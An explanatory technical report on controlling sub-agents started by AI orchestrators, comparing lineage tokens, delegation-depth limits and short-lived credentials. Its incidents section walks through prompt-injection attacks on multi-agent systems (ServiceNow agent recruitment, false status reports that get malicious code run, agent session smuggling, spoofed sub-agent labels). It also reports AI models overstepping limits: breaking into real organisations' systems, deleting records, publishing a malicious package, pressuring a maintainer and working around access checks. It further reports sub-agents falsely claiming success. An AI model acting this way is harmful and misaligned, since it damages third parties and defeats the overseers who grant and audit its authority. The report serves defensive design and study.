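# Governing sub-agents spawned by AI orchestrators: lineage tokens, delegation limits and short-lived credentials

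## Orchestrators, sub-agents and delegated authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software, called the runtime, carries it out. The model receives a list of tools, such as a web search or a file reader, and writes a structured request to use one. The runtime executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. On a large task, an agent may divide the work and start other agents to do the parts. An agent that does this is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are sub-agents.

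A sub-agent that has to read a company's files needs permission, and it normally gets that permission from the orchestrator, which got it from a person. If the sub-agent then starts an agent of its own, the permission moves a step further from the person who first gave it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, lists this "recursive delegation" as an open problem because the chains grow complex and no clear mechanism narrows the authority as it passes from agent to agent.

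### How an orchestrator starts a sub-agent

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent by making a tool call. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes the procedure. A developer can define kinds of sub-agent in advance, each with a description, standing instructions and a list of tools. The orchestrator's model chooses one based on its description, or uses a built-in general-purpose sub-agent, and writes a prompt for it. The runtime then opens a new conversation containing that prompt.

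A sub-agent starts with its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's prompt, its tool definitions and, by default, the project's instruction file. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. If the user typed "do not contact the suppliers" earlier, any other sub-agent learns of it only if the orchestrator repeats it or the project file contains it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe this loss as a security problem in its own right. The orchestrator summarizes the user's task, the sub-agent gets part of the summary, and the final action may have little to do with what the user approved.

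In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a developer can give a sub-agent a memory directory that persists between conversations. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the runtime loads the opening part of a memory file from that directory into the sub-agent's instructions each time the sub-agent starts. Enabling memory also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, which a developer who wanted a read-only sub-agent might not expect.

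In Claude Code, a child agent inherits the parent's permission settings, and it inherits the parent's tools unless the developer lists which to allow or deny. Credentials can reach the child without appearing in its prompt, because the runtime may let it use a connection that is already open. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach tools and data; the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) is its counterpart for communication between agents. If a child's definition names an MCP server that the session already uses, the child shares the parent's connection, and the service at the other end may be unable to tell which agent sent a request. A developer can instead define a server for the child alone, with a connection that opens when the child starts and closes when it finishes.

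Only the child's final message goes back to the parent. The child's searches, dead ends and intermediate results stay in its own conversation. By default, the child works in the background, so its report arrives some turns later. The orchestrator may condense the report further before the user sees it.

Much of the appeal of sub-agents comes from this isolation. A research agent can read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account, and several sub-agents can work at the same time. However, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent with loadable instructions frequently produced better work than a design with sub-agents, often faster and at lower cost. It recommends reserving sub-agents for parallel tasks, for cases where a crowded context measurably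 harms the results, and for agents that struggle to choose among too many tools.

A sub-agent may also start sub-agents of its own. The model decides when to start them and how many to start, and Anthropic writes that a single prompt "can grow into a tree of agents". The depth of the tree depends on the number of hops, where a hop is one delegation from the user or an agent to another agent. Its width depends on fan-out, the number of sub-agents that one agent starts.

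*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a November run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. An earlier version, published by Anthropic in September, took dozens of agents 11 days, with occasional direction from a researcher. In the November run, the lead split the problem and assigned the parts, and the helpers claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated machine without internet access, and every request to the database or the code repository passed through a gateway. A classifier checked each command before it ran, since no person could have approved a thousand agents' commands one by one. The researchers had fixed the two roles beforehand, so the run is evidence that a thousand agents can work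 under one lead, but it does not show how large a tree would grow if agents decided when to start new ones.

### A report on suppliers

A much smaller tree shows how authority passes from one agent to the next. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator for a report on a company's suppliers. The user allows it to search the web, read the supplier files and send email, and sets limits of 5.00 dollars, 30 minutes and three hops. The orchestrator starts a research agent and gives it search, file reading and 0.50 dollars to spend. The research agent then starts a search worker and gives it only search and 0.10 dollars.

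| Agent | Hops from the user | Permissions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | search, read supplier files, send email | 5.00 dollars |
| Research agent | 2 | search, read supplier files | 0.50 dollars |
| Search worker | 3 | search | 0.10 dollars |

The second column shows each agent's delegation depth. The search worker is at depth three and has used all the hops the user allowed, so it may not start another agent. No grant in the table may extend past the user's 30-minute limit.

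Each agent in the table holds part of the authority held by the agent above it. This follows a rule security engineers call attenuation, under which an agent may pass on no more authority than it has. Plain inheritance, which passes on all of it, is the most the rule allows. It would give the search worker all three permissions, including permission to send email, which its task doesn't require.

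The table omits the operator, the organization that deploys the agents and sets their policies. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties with a say in an agent's action in five layers: the user, the operator, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the services they act on. A user can ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator can install a tool that a particular user has no right to use. The supplier example assumes that the operator permits everything the user has granted.

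### Identity, permission and credentials

When the search worker sends a request, the service that receives it must establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may take the requested action (authorization). For an agent, South describes authorization as the question of whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organization, at this time. A mail server could identify the search worker beyond doubt and still be right to refuse its request. The verifier is the service or gateway that makes these checks on a token before allowing an action.

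The model's choice to call a tool therefore doesn't show that the call is permitted. Surapani and colleagues treat a language model as an unreliable subject for authorization, whose output is at most an input to the decision. Something outside the model has to make the decision and enforce it.

South also distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that logs in with the user's password impersonates the user, and nobody can tell from the service's records which of them acted. Under delegation, the agent shows that it acts on the user's behalf and remains identifiable as an agent. If three agents in a chain share one login, nobody can tell from the records which agent acted.

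Most credentials in use today are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An ordinary API key, the secret string one program uses to access another, is a bearer token. If the research agent's key leaks into a log file, the service cannot distinguish a thief from the agent. Proof of possession is stricter because the sender must also show that it holds the private key the token is bound to, so a copied token is useless on its own. But as Surapani and colleagues observe, proof of possession does not establish that the model had a legitimate reason to make the call.

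Private keys also make digital signatures possible. To sign a message, the sender computes a short value from the message and a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that no one has altered it since.

The other cryptographic tool is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so a record that contains the hash of an earlier record exposes any later change to that earlier record.

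None of this determines how much a credential should permit. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, expresses permissions as scopes. A typical scope covers sending email in general, without specifying the recipient, subject or task. If a user grants that scope for the supplier report, the mail service will treat any other email the agent writes as authorized until the token expires.

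### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Under the principle of least privilege, the classical answer to over-broad permission, each program gets only the authority its task requires. The opposite of least privilege in practice is ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to whatever a program does, so the program never has to indicate which permission it is using or on whose behalf.

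In 1988, Norman Hardy described what can go wrong with ambient authority. A commercial timesharing service offered a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory called SYSX so that it could store usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

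The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the user and the service and could not specify whose authority applied to a given request. The user had given it the file's name separately from any permission to use the file. One remedy is for the user to pass a capability instead, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. A user without a right to the billing file would have no capability to pass.

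Agents are deputies of this kind, and they are easier to confuse than a compiler. A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, the search worker might open a supplier's website that contains an instruction to email the customer's price list to an outside address. If the worker has inherited access to the files and the mail server, it can send the list using a valid credential and pass every identity check. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the agent uses the user's authority to follow text from a source that has none.

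The injected line can also travel up the chain, in the opposite direction to delegated authority. It can pass from the website to the worker, then through the worker's report to the research agent, and from there to the orchestrator, which in the supplier example may send email. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues keep separate records of who delegated authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and would have the verifier consult both. Claude Code partly filters reports as they return. It scans the sub-agent's final message and defuses text that imitates the runtime's control tags or the start of a new conversation turn. But Anthropic notes that the scan never removes or rewords what the sub-agent wrote, so an instruction in ordinary prose reaches the parent intact.

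### Three controls

Designers have proposed many ways to govern such chains, and three recur. A lineage token is a signed record of the delegations behind a request, meant to let a verifier trace the search worker's request back through the research agent and the orchestrator to the user. A limit on delegation depth should keep the chain within the number of hops that the user or operator allowed. A short-lived credential, issued to one agent for one task, should give a thief or a misled agent little access, and only for minutes.

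Surapani and colleagues call the field's terminology "unstable". A lineage token, in the sense used here, is called a delegation token in one design and a principal chain in another.

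## Incidents and attack experiments

Delegation between agents can fail in several ways:

- A sub-agent inherits authority that its task does not require.
- Hostile text that one agent reads steers another agent.
- The logs do not show which agent acted.
- Agents start more agents, or spend more money, than anyone intended.
- A credential keeps working after the task has ended.

Most of the controlled experiments below involve hostile text. Most of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems involved a single agent with too much access, and controls designed for chains of agents would have done little to stop them.

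### Authority that the task does not require

Companies use ServiceNow's software to keep support tickets and other internal records, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had shown that an attacker could make one of these agents recruit a more powerful one.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One summarized and categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then used an ordinary account, which could file tickets but not read other people's, to file a ticket with instructions planted in the description. When the administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave an attacker's account the administrator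 role and emailed data to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

The attack worked because a Now Assist agent runs, by default, with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction. Other defaults group agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behavior and updated its documentation. Costello does not say how many trials he ran, so his tests show that the attack can work but not how often it does. AppOmni sells a product for detecting such attacks.

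A short-lived credential covering only the ticket in question would have prevented the copying, provided the recruited agent had to use that credential instead of the administrator's session. The scope would have mattered more than the expiry, since the attack ran during the administrator's task. A depth limit would probably not have helped, because ServiceNow's central engine assigns work to both agents, so they may count as being at the same depth. A lineage token would have helped only with tracing, and it would have led to the administrator, who started the task. The person who wrote the planted instructions would not appear in the chain, because they had delegated nothing.

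*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found "subagent permission escalation" in under 0.01% of the model's outputs. This is an upper bound, but a rate just below it would still mean nearly 10,000 cases per hundred million outputs.

The break-ins of 2026 also involved excess authority, but those described in Anthropic's September assessment involved no sub-agents. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package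 on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

In each run, a single Claude instance worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours and did not try to coordinate with other agents. A depth limit would therefore have had no effect, and a lineage token could at most have tied the agent's actions to a particular test. A short-lived credential would not have closed the network connection, because the agent could use the connection without a credential. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

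Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026) quotes the institute's account of the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The account describes one agent and mentions no sub-agents. Based on this account, the three controls would have done no more than in the PyPI case, since the agent again needed little beyond an open connection.

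Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases in four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a token or fee that restricted access to data. None of the categories concerns delegation. A lineage token or depth limit would not have prevented the form submission, because the website checked for neither. Where a token restricted access, Claude found a way around the check, so a stricter token would have helped only if every route to the data required it.

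### Malicious code through a false status report

Hostile text can pass from one agent to another even when each agent behaves sensibly on its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In these experiments, the user makes an ordinary request, such as for the contents of a web page. The page contains text that resembles an error report. A sub-agent passes the text back as though it described the state of the task, and the orchestrator responds by having the attacker's program run.

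This attack targets what the researchers call metadata, meaning the status reports, error messages and progress updates that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. An orchestrator has to react to such messages to recover from real errors. The program used in most of the tests would have given the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The researchers changed the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop.

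The experiments used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although only the two OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. The main test combined two wordings of the user's request with three wordings of the false report, with 10 runs for each combination, or 60 runs for each pairing of a model with an orchestrator. Comparison tests used known prompt injections and direct requests to run malicious code.

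| Framework and type of orchestrator | False status report on a web page | Known prompt injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | no figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The percentages are approximate success rates averaged over the models. For AutoGen's fixed-order setup, the paper gives rates of 60 to 100% for the four individual models, which cannot average to 58%. Across all pairings, the rates ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash with MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini with AutoGen in fixed order.

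An attack could continue even after one agent had refused or flagged malicious code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the attacker's code as malicious and added warnings to it, but falsely reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

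These rates were measured on models from 2024 and are weak evidence of how often the same attack would work today. The design problem is less dated. The agent that ran the code normally had permission to run code, so a lineage token would have recorded a valid chain from the user through the orchestrator. The attack also required neither unusually deep delegation nor an expired credential. A credential limited to the task could have prevented it, because showing a web page does not require permission to run programs. But someone would have had to know that before the task began, and these systems are useful partly because the orchestrator can decide which agents it needs as it works.

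### The return-path problem

The experiments by Triedman and colleagues illustrate a general difficulty with delegation trees. Authority narrows on the way down, while text travels back up. If *A(x)* stands for the set of actions that agent *x* may take, attenuation guarantees that, in the supplier example,

*A*(search worker) ⊆ *A*(research agent) ⊆ *A*(orchestrator).

Because attenuation gives each sub-agent no more authority than its parent, text passed back up the chain reaches an agent with at least as much authority as the one that sent it. This is the return-path problem.

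For example, a supplier's website might contain a planted request to email out the price list. The search worker cannot send email, so it can at most include the request in its summary, perhaps as a step the supplier requires. The research agent repeats the request, and the orchestrator opens the price list and sends it.

The mail service checks the request's lineage token, which shows a single hop from the user to the orchestrator, with valid signatures. Neither the search worker nor the website appears in the token, because neither delegated anything to the orchestrator. The request comes from depth one, within the user's limit of three hops. The credential belongs to the orchestrator, covers email and has not reached the 30-minute limit. All three controls work as designed, but they don't stop the price list from leaving the company.

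An investigator could use the token to establish that the orchestrator sent the message under this user's grant. To find the website, the investigator would also need the separate record of content sources that Surapani and colleagues propose. The user could have prevented the leak by limiting the orchestrator's email permission to the user's own address. Attenuating permissions further down the tree could not substitute for this limit at the top.

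Attenuation still makes the attack harder. If the worker had inherited permission to read files and send email, the planted request would have needed to fool only one agent. Without those permissions, the request has to survive two summaries and then convince the orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues offer slight evidence that longer attacks fail more often. With GPT-4o in every role on CrewAI, a malicious web page led to remote control in 62% of runs and to the theft of personal data, which took more steps, in 27%. However, the agents had to carry out those extra steps themselves, and the attack didn't have to pass through more agents.

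### When the other agent is hostile

The supplier example assumes that one organization runs all three agents. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that can occur when an agent delegates to an outside agent that an attacker controls. In this attack, which Unit 42 called agent session smuggling, the outside agent uses the continuing conversation to slip in its own requests before it returns the expected answer.

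In two Unit 42 demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news over A2A. In one, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant disclosed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not requested. Unit 42 reports no success rates and had not seen attackers use the technique. It does not consider the attack a flaw in A2A, and it judges the risk lower where a single administrator controls every agent.

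A lineage token would not have prevented either outcome. It could have proved the research assistant's identity, but the research assistant was the attacker. Unit 42 recommends signed descriptions of agents as a defense against impostors and acknowledges that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. The depth limit is irrelevant because there was only one hop. A credential that allowed the financial assistant to read the portfolio and request news, but not to trade, would have prevented the purchase. It would not have prevented the leak in the first demonstration, because the assistant gave away information already in its context.

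Unit 42 recommends confirming sensitive actions with the user through a channel that the model cannot influence. In the supplier example, the mail service could hold the orchestrator's message until the user approved the recipient.

### Claimed identity

An orchestrator with several sub-agents must choose which to consult and which answer to act on. The runtime usually displays a label for each sub-agent, such as the name of its model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these labels influence that choice, using more recent models than the 2025 experiments did.

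The researchers wrote 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, including poisoned add-ons and web pages with injected instructions. In each task, an orchestrator had four sub-agents, three that worked for the user and one with a harmful private goal. The orchestrator could change files only through a sub-agent it had authorized. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in the OpenCode runtime and repeated part of the experiment in two others, OpenClaw and Pi. Across the 16 combinations of model and runtime, 27,826 of 30,240 attempted runs were valid.

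When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the harmful answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer in an average of 72.0% of cases, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. These rates cover only runs with such a contradiction, which were uncommon. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, about 3% of the total, in which the harmful sub-agent kept its authority despite contradicting evidence. A language model scored the runs, and its verdicts on this measure agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96 (Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

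The researchers then changed the labels without changing the models behind them. Under OpenCode, the orchestrator obtained the harmful answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which sub-agents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on what the agents finally did. The harmful answer governed execution in 18.1% of tasks with correct labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

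Consulting more sub-agents was of limited help. When the orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When the orchestrator had all four answers, the risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came later. Once a sub-agent had completed the dangerous action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

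A lineage token that carries a signed record of each sub-agent's identity could have prevented the false labels, but the harmful answer also determined what was executed in nearly a fifth of tasks with correct labels. In a small test with one orchestrator model, proving that the labels were genuine raised the final harm score by 0.2 to 6.5 points, depending on the runtime. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the proof making the labels more credible. A token meant for a verifier may therefore do harm if the runtime also shows its contents to the orchestrator's model as a reason for trust.

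All of these failures occurred even though the benchmark limited orchestration to one level, the minimum needed to have sub-agents. Read-only credentials for most sub-agents could have limited the damage, but one sub-agent had to be able to change files, and the orchestrator chose which one.

In all of these experiments, an orchestrator or a client agent assigns the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) looks at groups of Claude agents more broadly and reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. It finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Delegation records cover such groups poorly because one peer can influence another without assigning it anything.

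### Logs that do not identify the agent

In the ServiceNow tests, the agents acted with the administrator's privileges, so a log that recorded only the account would wrongly attribute the copying to the administrator. The supplier tree has the same weakness if its three agents share a connection to the file server. A lineage token would distinguish the search worker's requests from the research agent's, but it would only help trace a harmful action, not undo it.

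In Unit 42's demonstrations, the user had no reason to check the log. The financial assistant's log contained every hidden exchange, including 17 rows between the request for market news and the answer, but an ordinary chat interface would have shown only the answer. In this case, showing the user the agent's actions as they happen would be more useful than a better-signed log.

Even complete logs can take a long time to search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized internet access and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including sub-agent logs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. The wider search found no other incident as severe. A lineage token would let an investigator group the records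 of one delegation tree, but would not show which trees contained an incident.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed the literature and judged that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterward. They do not give a failure rate.

### Spawning and spending without limit

The attack experiments above were not designed to reveal runaway spawning, so they don't show how often a model left to decide for itself would start far too many sub-agents. Mao and colleagues capped the tree at one level, Triedman and colleagues used preset teams of agents, and Unit 42 used two agents.

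Martin reports that before the thousand-agent run on Fermat's Last Theorem, the researchers tried putting whole teams of agents on a single shared machine. At about 100 agents, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing capacity ran out. The problem resembled runaway spawning, but the researchers had chosen the number of agents themselves.

The case is still useful for judging the controls. All 999 helpers in the later run worked directly under the lead agent, so a depth limit would have allowed them all. A lineage token would have shown which agent started them, and giving each helper its own short-lived credential would have limited what it could do, but neither would have limited the number of helpers. The run produced roughly 2 billion output tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. Only a limit on fan-out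 or an aggregate budget (a single limit on spending or actions for the whole tree) would have bounded that total.

### Credentials that outlive the task

In the supplier example, the research agent might finish in five minutes, but its credential is valid for 30. For the remaining 25 minutes, anyone who obtains a copy of it can read the supplier files, unless the file server also requires proof of possession.

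An accident in experiments by Triedman and colleagues shows the risk of letting authority outlast the task. They asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several attack files. The system did so, then explored the folder without being told to, found one of the attack files and ran it. A credential that expired when the agents delivered the description would have prevented this. One with a fixed life of even a few minutes might not have, because the system kept working after it finished the task. A depth limit would not have helped, and a lineage token could have shown only that the later actions descended from a request to describe one file.

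The PyPI incident also involved stolen credentials. Anthropic reports that one of the systems that installed the malicious package leaked credentials, which Claude Mythos 5 used to enter a security vendor's database. Shorter-lived credentials would have left less time for this. Proof of possession could have made the copied credentials useless, unless the malicious package could also use the private key on the machine where it ran. The organization running the agent could not have applied either measure, because the credentials belonged to someone else.

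## Lineage tokens: recording who delegated what to whom

Designers have proposed three ways to record a chain of delegations. An authorization server can issue a new token for each delegation, each agent can add an entry to the token it holds, or the infrastructure can keep the record and give each agent only an identity.

### A new token at every hop

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens after a user consents. Many of these are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of a list of named values, called claims, and the issuer's signature over the list. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards, and one of them, RFC 8693, covers delegation. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) defines how a program can trade one token for another and how the new token can name the party acting for the user. In the supplier example, the exchange could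 run as follows:

1. The user consents, and the server issues a token with the user as its subject and the orchestrator as the current actor.
2. The orchestrator passes this token to the research agent. The research agent sends it to the server with a second token that proves the research agent's own identity, and the server returns a new token with the research agent as the current actor.
3. The search worker repeats the exchange, starting from the research agent's token.

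The server can reduce the scope each time. The worker's token would then contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-worker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim names the current actor, and each claim nested inside it names the actor before.

Under the standard, a service making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors, recorded in nested claims, are "informational only", so they can help an investigation but can't be used to control access. Suppose the company learns that an attacker has taken over the research agent. The search service could find the research agent's name in the worker's token, but the standard would not let it refuse the request for that reason.

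The restriction makes sense because the earlier agents sign nothing. Only the server signs the token, so anyone who reads it has to trust that the server copied the history correctly. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, would add independently signed evidence of earlier hops for this reason. The gap matters little if one company's server issues every token, but it matters more when a chain crosses several organizations, each with its own server, and the last server signs a history it received from the others.

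Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and in whether the chain can be verified or is only declared. Counting the entries in a chain can also overstate the number of agents involved. One developer found that an agent appeared twice in the nested claims after exchanging the same token twice, for example to narrow it for another service.

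Token exchange records the original chain in nested claims, so Prakash (2026) goes too far in writing in *AIP* that it leaves no record. He is right to object that an agent has to contact the authorization server before every delegation, because only that server can narrow a token.

### Why the holder of a JWT cannot narrow it

Suppose the research agent holds a JWT for searching and file reading and wants to give the search worker a token for searching alone. If the agent deletes file reading from the list of claims, the issuer's signature, which covers the original list, no longer matches. The agent would need the issuer's private key to sign the shorter list. Without it, the agent can either ask the issuer for a new token or hand over its own, which would also let the worker read files.

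The research agent can get around this limitation by signing a second, narrower JWT with its own key and sending it along with the first. The search service must then check that the issuer signed the first token, that the first token names the research agent's key, and that the second grants no more than the first. Several proposals from 2026 work roughly this way, including *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) and *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026).

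### Macaroons

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone. They rely on a keyed hash, which takes a secret key as well as the data, so only someone with the key can compute the result.

Suppose a company gateway issues the orchestrator a macaroon for all three permissions in the supplier example. The gateway has a secret root key *K* and computes

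*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier),

where HMAC is the keyed hash and the identifier refers to the user's grant. Before delegating, the orchestrator adds a restriction, called a caveat, and uses *s*₀ as the key for the next hash. The research agent does the same with *s*₁:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "search and file reading only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "search only").

The search worker receives the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. It can add a third caveat but cannot remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which nobody can feasibly compute from *s*₂.

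To check the token, a verifier starts from *K*, recomputes each value in turn and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then confirms that the request satisfies every caveat. Because verification requires *K*, every verifier can also forge macaroons, as Prakash points out. Anyone with *K* can compute *s*₀ for any identifier and leave out the caveats. If the search service holds *K* so that it can check the worker's query, it can also make itself a token for the supplier files. A company can contain the problem by using a different root key for each service or by sending all checks through one gateway, but an outside service then cannot verify the token by itself.

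Macaroons have another weakness as lineage tokens. The hash chain records how authority was narrowed and proves that someone who held the token added each caveat, but it does not identify that holder. The search worker could add a caveat labeled as the orchestrator's, and the hashes would still match.

### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit, an open token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer puts a new public key in the token's first block and signs the block. The matching private key travels with the token. To add a block, the holder generates another key pair, puts the new public key in the block, signs the block with the private key that came with the token, and passes on only the new private key. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, which it uses to check the first block. It then checks each later block with the public key in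 the block before it.

The search worker can't remove the last block to regain permission to read files, because it never received the shorter token's private key. The search service can verify a chain of blocks without being able to forge one.

Biscuit is only a token format, so it doesn't define how to find an agent's public key, send a token over MCP or A2A, or record the result of a task. Prakash adds these in the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), in which each agent signs its block with its own key. AIP uses an ordinary JWT when there is only one hop. To move from that JWT to a chain, the issuer must issue a new token, for the reason given above.

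An AIP chain contains an authority block, a delegation block for each further hop and, optionally, a completion block. For the supplier report, the fields could be filled in like this:

| Field | Block 0: authority | Block 1: delegation | Block 2: delegation | Block 3: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | user's system | orchestrator | research agent | search worker |
| Recipient | orchestrator | research agent | search worker | none |
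| Tools | search, read supplier files, send email | search, read supplier files | search | none |
| Budget | 500 cents | 50 cents | 10 cents | none |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | no later than block 0 | a few minutes | none |
| Maximum delegation blocks | 2 | none | none | none |
| Context | none | "compile supplier profiles" | "find current supplier addresses" | none |
| Outcome | none | none | none | completed, hash of the result, 3 cents spent, self-reported |

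AIP counts only delegation blocks. The user's grant to the orchestrator is in the authority block, so the three hops in the supplier example correspond to a maximum of two delegation blocks. The context field records why each agent delegated, and a verifier must reject any delegation block where this field is empty.

The search service fetches the public key of the user's system from a published identity document, checks every signature and then evaluates the conditions in the blocks. AIP uses Datalog, a small logic language, for these conditions, such as one that allows only the "search" tool. A request must meet the conditions in every block, so an additional block can only take permissions away. The signatures only stop an agent from removing or altering a condition. The narrowing itself depends on verifiers evaluating the conditions correctly, which AIP assumes they do, although Prakash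 calls the narrowing a cryptographic guarantee.

The budget field sets a ceiling for each token, but the verifier doesn't keep a running total. The research agent could start 20 search workers with 50 cents each, and every token would be valid even though the agent itself had only 50 cents to spend. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the runtime.

AIP's handling of short-lived agents also weakens its record of who did what. A parent agent generates the key pair for each short-lived sub-agent it starts, and the public key serves as the sub-agent's identity. This avoids registering every such sub-agent, but the parent could use the private key to sign a completion block in the sub-agent's name unless the runtime prevents the parent from accessing the key.

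### Records kept by the infrastructure

AAuth, a protocol Dick Hardt has submitted to the IETF, keeps the delegation chain with a person server, so agents don't have to carry it. The person server represents the user and approves each agent's access. AAuth is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months unless its author updates it.

In AAuth, an agent doesn't choose its own identity. The company that runs the agent platform issues it, and a sub-agent's identity token includes the name of its parent. As Hardt (2026), in *AAuth-Protocol*, sets out, a sub-agent may not contact the person server itself. If the research agent wants to read the supplier files, the following happens:

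1. The orchestrator obtains a token from the person server that identifies the user to the file server and works only with the research agent's key. It passes the token to the research agent.
2. The research agent presents the token to the file server, which returns a signed statement of the access that the agent needs. The research agent passes the statement to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator sends the statement to the person server, along with the research agent's identity token. The person server confirms that the identity token names the orchestrator as the parent and checks the request against the orchestrator's own grant.
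4. If the grant covers the request, the person server issues an access token for the research agent's key, and the orchestrator passes it on.

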